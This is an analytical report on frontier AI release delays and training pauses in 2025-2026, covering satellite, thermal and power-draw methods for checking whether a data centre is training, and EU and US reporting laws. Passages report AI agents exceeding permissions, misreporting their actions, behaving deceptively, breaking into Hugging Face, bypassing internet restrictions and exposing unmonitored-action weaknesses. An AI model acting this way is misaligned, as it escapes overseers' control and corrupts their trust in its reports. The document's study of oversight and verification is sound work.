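DeepSeek's next major model was also late in 2025, and press reports attributed the delay to problems with Huawei's chips. If the reports were right, the delay mostly reflected the state of Huawei's hardware and software. A chip can be good enough to run a finished model for users but still cause trouble in training, where thousands of chips must work together for weeks and a fault in one can interrupt the rest.

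A general shortage of chips is a less obvious explanation for the delay. If SemiAnalysis's estimate of the Nvidia chips available to DeepSeek was roughly right, DeepSeek-V3's main training run used only about 4 percent of them, so the company could have trained another model of the same size without Huawei's chips. But it may have wanted a much larger model, needed the Nvidia chips for other work or been under pressure to use Chinese ones.

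DeepSeek later released V4, so the delay had not ended its ability to produce major new models. The release alone does not show whether Huawei's chips had become good enough for training, because DeepSeek could have trained V4 on Nvidia chips and used Huawei's to serve users. To judge Huawei's progress, an outsider needs to know which chips DeepSeek used to train V4 and for how long. DeepSeek disclosed this information for V3.

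### The models held back in 2026

OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 after the US government asked for more tests over national security concerns. When Grok 4.5 came out in July, Republic World expected GPT-5.6 within a day. A hold of a few weeks suggests the model was almost ready in June, so the delay is very weak evidence about OpenAI's ability to build it.

In August OpenAI paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its ability to attack computer systems. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, initially to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that it had built the model on its largest training run so far,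 with more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. The August pause was not a sign that OpenAI was running out of ways to improve its models.

GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The model was less likely than its predecessor to give up when a task became hard. But according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it was not good enough at staying within its instructions and permissions, and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. Internal tests also found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor.

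An agent that exceeds its permissions is dangerous, and it is also a bad product because customers can't leave it to work alone. "Safety hold" and "disappointing results" are therefore both fair descriptions of what happened. Neither implies that GPT-6.1 was worse at finishing difficult tasks. Its persistence may have contributed to the problem, since a model that keeps trying has more opportunities to try something its user didn't allow.

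OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 but reportedly kept its base model, the pretrained model underneath, for further training. The timing of GPT-6.2 supports this, because OpenAI released it on 17 November, only 50 days after confirming the hold. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also paused training of its most capable models and resumed only recently. Even without the pause, a new pretraining run as long as GPT-4.5's (at least 90 days) would not have fitted into that time. Unless another large run was already well under way in September, OpenAI probably built GPT-6.2 on a pretrained model it already had when it shelved GPT-6.1.

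InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, at less than a third of the cost. On GDPval v2, a test of professional work, it scored 6.2 percent higher and produced 22 percent less text. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also emphasizes better results with fewer output tokens. These figures compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so they don't show how much of the improvement GPT-6.1 had already achieved.

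The length of this delay, too, depends on how it is defined. GPT-6.1 never came out, so its delay has no end date. If GPT-6.2 counts as its replacement, OpenAI was 17 days late, measured from the end of October. A list of release dates would show no new version of Astra for 75 days, from 3 September to 17 November, although OpenAI was testing a newer one for much of that time.

### The gap between internal and released models

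In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. On 30 November he disclosed a further hold, and news reports differed on how much it covered. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, but noted that Anthropic was still updating its top models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* said the hold applied to some frontier models until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse improved.

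A developer can use a model long before selling it. Anthropic's new rules require staff to wait 14 days after training before using a new model for research on making later models more capable, though they can use it for safety and security work as soon as the company approves it for internal use. The wait would have little purpose if Anthropic normally used its models only after public release.

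Holding finished models before release distorts the measured rate of progress only when the length of the delay changes. Suppose a developer's best internal model gains 15 index points a year. If every release comes two months after the model is ready, outsiders also see 15 points a year, two months late. If the delay grows from two months to five during the year, the public models cover only nine months of internal progress, or about 11 points. The developer appears to have slowed by a quarter, although its internal rate of progress hasn't changed. When the delay shrinks again, progress will look faster than it is.

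Developers have waited several months between training a model and releasing it before. The wait between GPT-4.5's main training run and its release was probably at least as long as the hold on Mythos, although post-training must have taken up part of that wait. This is a reason to doubt that the gap has grown across the whole industry.

A delay of the same length conceals more improvement if progress is faster. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Tech Trenches, METR found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a four-month delay conceals as much improvement as an eight-month delay did earlier.

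The same post gives reasons for caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR called what it learned from staff very hard to interpret. The blogger also found several new Claude models worse for his own programming work than the ones they replaced. Progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to a customer's messy software, and an unreleased model can have faults like those of GPT-6.1. It is therefore easier to establish the length of a delay than how much more useful the unreleased model is than the released ones.

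Internal use may matter more as models get better at AI research. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model that the company rates "high" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. If such a model helps its developer for months before release, the next model may arrive sooner than one would expect from the public record.

### Which delays become news

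People disappointed by a delay sometimes talk to journalists. When a training run finishes early, fewer people have a reason to leak it, and the developer may use the extra time for more testing. Reports therefore overstate how often projects run late.

If the press is more likely to report delays than early finishes, delays will seem more common than they are. Suppose five of ten projects finish before their internal dates and five finish after. If the press reports 60 percent of the late projects and 5 percent of the early ones, it will report, on average, 3 delays and 0.25 early finishes. About 92 percent of the reported projects would then be late, although the true share is half. These reporting rates are hypothetical, since nobody knows the actual ones.

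The date a project reportedly missed can be just as uncertain. Unnamed sources described Microsoft's expectation for Orion, and Behemoth's dates were internal. An internal target may also be deliberately ambitious, in which case missing it is normal.

Anthropic's latest delay shows how little outsiders may know about a delay even when the company announces it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that Anthropic has often given up revenue or parts of its commercial lead for its mission. It also announces that pretraining of the next model will start in January 2027 instead of November 2026, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

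Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the November date and nobody outside will see when pretraining begins. But Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, where it told investors that it had recently chosen to put off pretraining a new model for "more than a month". A false statement there would have carried legal risk, so the blogger accepts that Anthropic rescheduled something. The earlier disclosure makes it unlikely that the company invented the delay for the essay, though it doesn't confirm either date.

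The prospectus described the delay as a risk to revenue, while the essay, written for a different audience, described it as an example of responsible conduct. The blogger notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the essay made headlines, but that index funds had to buy the stock that day. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay. Still, a company can benefit from publicising a delay, just as it can from publicising an early date.

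Readers can infer almost nothing about Anthropic's current capability from the delay. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos in November, and the postponed model would not have reached customers for months anyway. Business Today reports that smaller experiments are continuing. If they produce better methods, the later run may make up some of the lost time. But Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety work, which could slow those experiments, and it may extend the delay if the safety work isn't ready by January.

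### When repeated delays are evidence of difficulty

Delays are still worth noticing. If several competitors run into trouble at about the same time, they may well share an obstacle, and an observer who dismissed every report as gossip would miss it.

Delay reports are weaker evidence of a technical problem if they are also common when nothing is wrong. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that developers share a technical obstacle. Each developer has an 80 percent chance of a reported delay if the obstacle exists, and a 50 percent chance if it doesn't. One report raises the observer's estimate from 20 to 29 percent. Reports about three developers raise it to 51 percent if they are independent. If all three rely on the same sources, or if journalists went looking for more delays after the first story, the estimate should stay much closer to 29 percent.

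The reports also have to concern the same difficulty. In 2024 and 2025, separate teams at OpenAI and Meta both struggled to make a very large model as good as they had hoped. That was fair evidence that larger pretraining was yielding less than developers expected. DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's chips doesn't add to that evidence, because OpenAI and Meta weren't relying on those chips. A delay caused by a data centre having no power doesn't add to it either.

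Even a real obstacle may block only one way of improving models. The pessimistic forecast drawn from Orion was wrong because OpenAI made progress with reasoning models. To infer a general slowdown from repeated delays, an observer would also need evidence that developers had no good alternative, such as test scores that stop rising at several companies for longer than the usual interval between releases.

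In 2026 the common difficulty has instead been safety. OpenAI held back a model that exceeded its permissions, and Anthropic is holding some back because its defences against misuse are not good enough. The two decisions aren't fully independent, since both companies' leaders had called for a slower pace and faced similar public pressure. But they are reasonable evidence that safeguards are developing more slowly than the models' abilities. If that continues, the public will see new models later while the companies' internal models keep improving. Once the safeguards catch up, several overdue releases could arrive close together and look like a sudden acceleration.

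## Telling whether a data centre is training, serving users or idle

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed pauses of its own. By the time of these announcements, OpenAI's two weeks were over and Anthropic had restarted most of its paused training, so anyone who wanted to check had to rely on images and measurements that already existed.

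### What each company stopped

| Announcement | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research, customer products |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Outside cybersecurity tests and high-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training, with some still paused on 31 August | Not specified |
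| OpenAI, 25 September | "Training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models | 6 to 11 days, until 1 October | Not specified |
| Anthropic, 30 November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Smaller experiments |

OpenAI's two-week training pause in August covered only reinforcement learning, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which doesn't mention pretraining. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued. The affected work didn't all stop or restart on the same day. Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored this work one workload at a time. On 1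 September, four days after restarting the large run, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Anthropic's August pause mostly concerned cybersecurity. After three incidents in July, the company stopped external cybersecurity tests of its models and briefly paused internal ones while it improved isolation and monitoring, according to iXBT's *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026). It also stopped using high-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks.

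It is less clear what OpenAI paused in September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI stopped that run permanently and then decided on a wider pause. In the sentence quoted in the table, "with tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference. If it applies to all three, pretraining could have continued, because a model doesn't use tools while it learns to predict text. The press took the sentence to mean all training of the top models.

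Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI saying that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI didn't mention pretraining here either, so the narrower reading is more likely, though not certain. Eleven days before 1 October is 20 September, when only the one run had stopped. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the wider decision to Friday 25 September, so the wider pause would have lasted about six days.

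OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, so outsiders went 22 days without a statement that the pause was over. Governments also depend on companies to tell them. In August a White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026) uses "pause" for a delay that Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus and attributed to work on preventing theft of the model's weights. The training run had not begun, so this was not a pause in the same sense, and an observer would find no drop in activity.

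### Heat, fans and generators

A thermal camera can show whether a data centre's outdoor cooling equipment is giving off heat. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to establish when a data centre is operating. Ordinary satellite images provide weaker evidence. They can show vapour or turning fans, as at Huawei's Horinger site, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that parked vehicles may be the only sign of activity at a finished data centre, and they indicate little more than that staff are probably there.

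Some satellites also carry thermal cameras. Satellite Vu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises images at 3.5 metres per pixel. One of the 5.5-metre fans at Google's Omaha data centre would cover about two pixels, so the images could show that a row of coolers is warm but could hardly show which fans are running. The company claims it can often see a data centre start up days or weeks before the public announcement. It also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", but thick cloud blocks thermal infrared.

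The best public test of thermal evidence comes from Vineland, New Jersey, where DataOne is building a site for Nebius with six planned buildings of 50 MW each. SynMax flew a thermal drone over the site on 9 March 2026 (SynMax, *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, 2026) and again on 3 June. SynMax's *Still Cold* (2026) reports that the June flight found no heat from either of the first two buildings, although many sources listed 100 MW there as operational. Three weeks later, SynMax's *The Weekly Vulcan Report* (2026) described the first clear sign that the first building was working. Epoch AI (2026) followed the site with satellite images, and the news organisation Floodlight filmed it with its own thermal drone for *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law’*.

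| Date in 2026 | Observer | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| January or February | SemiAnalysis | Satellite images | First 50 MW complete |
| 9 March | SynMax | Thermal drone | Site did not match reports that it was operating |
| 3 June | SynMax | Thermal drone | No heat from either building |
| 25 June | SynMax | Thermal drone | About 25 of 62 generators running, parts of the first building's cooling warm |
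| 12 July | Epoch AI | Satellite image | 50 MW of IT power, with newly delivered chillers not yet operating |
| Date not given | Floodlight | Thermal drone | At least 45 of 62 generators running |

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Epoch AI estimates the power a site could supply to its computers, so 50 MW can be right even when nothing is running. SemiAnalysis dated the completion of the building's equipment, and the tenant may then have taken months to install and test its chips. The different generator counts could each be correct for a different day. Still, SynMax sells this kind of evidence and benefits when other trackers are wrong. Each flight also records only one moment, and the first building went from cold to partly warm in the 22 days between SynMax's June flights.

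Thermal images are better for refuting a claim about what a data centre is doing than for confirming one. A building with cold coolers is very unlikely to be training a large model or serving many users, but one with warm coolers could be doing either, or testing new equipment. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* found all the heat exchangers at two Stargate buildings warm to a similar degree and inferred that the computers inside were sharing the load evenly. The warmth suggests the buildings were in use, but a large training run or a busy chatbot could produce the same pattern. A shared cooling system also evens out temperatures between racks, so the heat exchangers could be similarly warm even if the load was uneven.

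### Why training makes power rise and fall

Electricity use is more informative than heat because it can change within a fraction of a second. In a large pretraining run, each chip works through its own share of the data, then all the chips exchange results before starting the next step. Calculating takes much more power than exchanging results, and the chips go through this cycle in sync, so their power use rises and falls together.

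When chips serve users, they answer requests that arrive at different times. While some are working hard, others are waiting, and most of the variation cancels out. If a chip's power use typically differs from its average by an amount *d*, the total for *N* chips differs from its average by about

*N* × *d*, if all the chips rise and fall together

√*N* × *d*, if each chip varies independently

If 100,000 chips each vary by 0.5 kilowatts and do so in step, as in training, the site's load moves by about 50 MW above and below its average. If they vary independently, it moves by about 0.16 MW. Chips that serve a large model work in groups, so the real variation from serving would be greater. With groups of 72, it would be about 1.3 MW, still a small fraction of the swing from training.

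*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes swings in power use with data from real training jobs. The swings grow with the size of the job, and they can physically damage grid equipment if their rhythm matches certain critical frequencies of the power system. The paper considers several remedies. Software can give chips extra work during lulls, chips can limit how fast their power use changes, and batteries in the data centre can charge when the computers need less power and discharge when they need more.

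All of these remedies weaken the clearest external sign of training, which is large swings in power draw. A battery between the computers and the grid can make the load at the utility's meter nearly steady, much like that of a site serving users. Readings taken between the battery and the computers would still show the swings, but if the smoothing happens in the chips or software, even those readings would be flatter. A steady load therefore doesn't rule out a large training run.

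The readings also have to be frequent. A training step typically lasts seconds, so a meter that records one average per hour misses the swings in power. This is why *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) can describe a data centre's load as high, continuous and flat compared with most commercial buildings, whose power use rises and falls over the day. Hourly data can't show the steps of a training run, but they may show whether a site is busy, and perhaps a daily rhythm if most of its work is answering users in one region.

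Few outsiders have even hourly data on a data centre's power use. Utilities meter their large customers but rarely publish figures for individual sites. The data centre's operator can measure each building or rack, and the developer knows which job each chip is running. Colossus 2 had no grid connection in the first half of 2026, so no utility could have measured its load.

### Why a pause may leave no trace

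Suppose a site's computers draw 800 MW, and a developer pauses a training run that uses a quarter of the chips. Suppose also that a chip serving users draws 80 percent as much power as it did in training, and that an idle chip draws 20 percent as much.

| What happens to the chips | Power drawn by the computers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| They move to another training run | 800 MW | None |
| They serve users | 760 MW | −5% |
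| They stay on but idle | 640 MW | −20% |
| Staff switch them off | 600 MW | −25% |

A company that pays for chips by the hour has a strong reason to choose one of the first two options. Even the 20 percent drop would be hard to see from outside. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power wouldn't show it, because they measure capacity rather than use. A utility would notice the drop but couldn't tell whether a pause, a fault or maintenance had caused it.

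Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in the summer, is especially hard to tell apart from serving users, because both involve generating answers. In reinforcement learning, only the chips that update the model's weights must regularly synchronise, so a site's power pattern might change very little if it switched to serving users.

Safety work also uses chips. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, so some of its computers were busy even though they weren't being used for training. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in probably added less to the load. Experts told Fortune that its computing cost $4 million to $15 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that would occupy about 6,000 to 22,000 H100s for two weeks, roughly 1 percent or less of the capacity Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had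 at the end of 2025. After the restart, the same training needed more computing because of new monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covers. A higher load in October would therefore not necessarily mean more training.

Shared sites are also harder to interpret, because one user's work could fall as another's rises. Colossus 2, for example, has at least three users. A developer may also spread its training over several sites, so an observer would have to watch all of them to tell whether a run had paused or moved.

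If a developer claimed to have switched off a whole data centre, outsiders could check, because the cooling equipment would soon go cold. None of the pauses in 2026 involved such a claim.

### What a formal agreement would need

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory examined how countries could enforce an international agreement that limits AI development. They divide enforcement into three tasks: finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and making sure that chips in known data centres are not used to break the rules. Checking a claimed pause at OpenAI or Anthropic mainly involves the third task, because observers already know where many of the largest data centres are.

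Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images are reliable for finding data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if the owner isn't trying to hide them. Below that size, the cooling equipment looks like that of ordinary buildings. The threshold rests on one analysis, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Observers with better methods might find smaller sites.

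Electricity records can narrow the search, but getting them requires the utilities' cooperation, and other businesses have the same steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10.3 gigawatts. Neither satellite images nor electricity records would show which model a data centre is training.

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on checks inside the building to tell whether a data centre is training, serving users or idle. Inspectors would have continuing access to the chips. They would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and could rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. If doubts remained, operators would switch the chips off and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these measures to be technically sufficient, though some methods are unfinished. They do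 not assess whether companies or governments would accept the measures. Of the eight proposals they compare, seven include on-site inspectors, six include satellites and five include monitoring of electricity use.

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused, each decided for itself what to stop, and neither had agreed with an outside body on what would count as stopping.

### Evaluators inside the companies

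In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and examine its models and safety practices. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. They could resolve much of the uncertainty about a training pause if they had access to the system that assigns chips to jobs, because its records would show when a training run stopped and what the chips did next. Evaluators who only tested finished models or interviewed staff would learn much less.

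METR has since published its study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to an independent evaluation in October, although METR's work inside the company had begun in August. The two dates may refer to different projects, since Anthropic said in August that METR would review the July incidents. Neither UNN nor Tech Trenches mentions METR checking whether any training had stopped. METR's access appears to have ended in late October, before the postponed pretraining was originally due to start.

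METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also did a pilot review at OpenAI. On 22 October they reported several new weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times. The review took place "earlier in 2026", possibly before Altman's pledge, so it isn't clear evidence that OpenAI has carried out the pledge.

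These reviews are voluntary, so the companies have a large say in what evaluators see and publish, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence showed. An evaluator might not be free to report that a pause was shorter than announced, or to publish the records that confirm a pause took place as announced.

Evaluators would need the job records, because staff may not know whether a run has stopped or should have. In the incident of 20 September, OpenAI's training run did not stop automatically as expected, and there was confusion about whether it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Anthropic's planned pretraining run in January 2027 could be a simpler test. An evaluator with access to the job records could establish when it began. Someone measuring the site's power from outside would need frequent readings, a run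 large enough to stand out from the other work, and a load that had not been smoothed by batteries or software.

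## What the law makes developers report

OpenAI and Anthropic admit outside evaluators voluntarily and can limit what the evaluators see. Laws entitle regulators to some information, but much less than someone tracking training schedules would want. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require developers to publish when a training run will start or finish.

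| Law | Compute threshold | What developers report about compute, dates or capacity | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Estimated training compute; training time and energy on request | European Commission |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Current and planned training; location and capacity of large clusters | Federal government |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Release date, but no compute figure | The public |
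| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | No compute figure or training dates | Not applicable |

### The notice to the European Commission

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will.

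Developers usually know this before training begins, because they have to reserve the chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore tell them to estimate the compute before pretraining starts and to send the notice then if the estimate is above the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep track of the compute in case the total rises above it. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

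The notice should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it. The guidelines don't require a start date, so the Commission may know about a planned run but not when it will begin. If Anthropic expects its January run to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and plans to sell the model in Europe, a notice was probably due before the run, and the postponement would not necessarily have changed the notice's contents.

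One notice can also cover several products, because the Commission treats a pretrained model and all the same developer's later work on it as a single model. If OpenAI built GPT-6.2 on a pretrained model it had already reported, it may not have needed a new notice.

The law has a gap for models that stay inside a company. Zhang (2026), in a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, notes that the AI Act's definition leaves out models used for research before they go on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* narrows the gap somewhat by covering internal use that is essential for providing a product to others. It is unclear whether using an unreleased model to help develop the next one would qualify.

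### A model near the threshold

Suppose a developer plans a model with 100 billion parameters, all active for every token, and 15 trillion training tokens. The token method gives

6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9.0×10²⁴ FLOP

This is below the threshold, so the developer does not have to give notice. The developer then decides to have the model write 6 trillion tokens of practice text, keep the best 1 trillion and train on those as well. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six.

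| Work | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens | 9.0×10²⁴ |
| Writing 6 trillion tokens | 1.2×10²⁴ |
| Training on the best 1 trillion | 0.6×10²⁴ |
| Total | 1.08×10²⁵ |

The model is now above the threshold, and the developer has two weeks from the decision to notify the Commission. If the Commission counted only the text the developer kept, the total would be 9.8×10²⁴ FLOP and no notice would be due. It also counts the discarded text because the developer had to produce all the text to select the best.

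The Commission excludes from the total any computing used for failed experiments, safety tests and the training of separate models that grade answers. When a larger model generates private training data for a smaller one, the computing used to generate the data counts, but the computing used to train the larger model doesn't. A total calculated by these rules can therefore differ from an outside estimate even if both are accurate.

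Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A report of 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP could thus describe a model trained with anything from 7.7×10²⁴ to 1.4×10²⁵ FLOP. The original estimate of 9.0×10²⁴ would be within the permitted error even if the true figure were 1.17×10²⁵, so a model over the threshold could go unreported until the developer improved its estimate.

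The permitted error is still much smaller than the error in most outside estimates. The top of the permitted range is less than twice the bottom, whereas for estimates in Epoch AI's most confident grade it is nine times the bottom. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained for 370,000 H100-hours at an assumed 50 percent utilisation uses 6.5×10²³ FLOP. At 30 percent utilisation, the result would be 40 percent lower. Even an outsider who knew the exact chip-hours could therefore miss the 30 percent standard by guessing the utilisation wrong.

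### What the regulator can ask for

Developers covered by the AI Act must also keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used, the training time and the energy consumption. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can request this documentation. A form in the EU's voluntary code of practice has fields for the training time in both calendar days and chip-days. Dividing chip-days by calendar days gives the average number of chips in use, which outsiders can rarely learn.

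The AI Office can check the reported compute against the reported energy use. At 16-bit speed and 40 percent utilisation, training the model in the example would take about 7.6 million H100-hours. Each H100 draws about 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the other computing equipment, so the computers would use about 9 gigawatt-hours. A developer that reported a third of that energy would have to explain why. However, the Commission seems in no hurry to add detailed rules on energy. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission gave energy reporting a low priority for the year.

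Some developers will document their models in their own way. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter article, reports that xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security and that Meta didn't sign at all. Both must still comply with the law, but they don't have to use the code's form.

The Commission must keep confidential any information it collects that contains trade secrets. Companies that build products on a model receive separate documentation, which covers the model's architecture and parameters but not its training compute. The public gets only a summary of the training content.

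### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can request documents, test models itself, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties began a year earlier, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

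The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. As Mondaq describes them, neither set focused on compute or training dates. The Commission was still reviewing replies in October, according to the news site Arab48, which notes that a request does not imply a breach.

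The AI Office has relied mainly on informal talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers when talks fall short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The Commission has taken a harder tone in public. Asked on 11 September about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

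A developer that never sends a notice is hard to catch by reading documents. The Commission has opened a whistleblower channel and is supported by a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The channel may be more useful than the panel for finding missing notices, since employees who plan a training run know its intended size.

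### The American order of 2023

The United States briefly had a reporting duty much closer to what observers of training schedules want. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make companies report current and planned training of models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that had fast enough links between its machines and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision.

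In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports covering the past quarter and plans for the following six months. Officials would have learned the capacity of Colossus and xAI's training plans, but the public would not have seen the reports.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never completed the rule. His replacement order called for an AI action plan and put no reporting duty on developers. In its last days, the Biden administration had also issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes the framework as setting requirements for models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

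### State laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that releases such a model must publish a report with the release date, intended uses and other basic facts. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The public cannot obtain these summaries through records requests. SB 53 does not require developers to disclose training compute or training dates, even to the state.

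New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, with the same compute threshold. It gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. A report might reveal that a model was in training on a certain day, but the Act requires one only when something has gone wrong.

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, covers the development of models as well as their release, according to Zhang, although the main disclosures in the state laws still depend on release. Zhang also describes annual third-party audits, which appear to come from the Illinois act, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require independent audits. An auditor could compare a company's safety claims with its internal records, but might have no reason to check when a training run began.

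### What outsiders can infer

A developer's notice to the Commission can be confidential, but the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A listed model probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, though the Commission can also add models below that threshold because of their capabilities. If a model appears on the list before its release, outsiders can infer that the developer had at least planned the training run by then. A model's absence from the list is weaker evidence, because a developer can persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.

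Knowing that one of the largest models has passed 10²⁵ FLOP adds little information. At the capacity Epoch AI estimated for June, Colossus 2 could perform that many operations in about six hours, assuming 16-bit speed and 40 percent utilisation. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and expected around 165 by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it hadn't committed to doing so by April.

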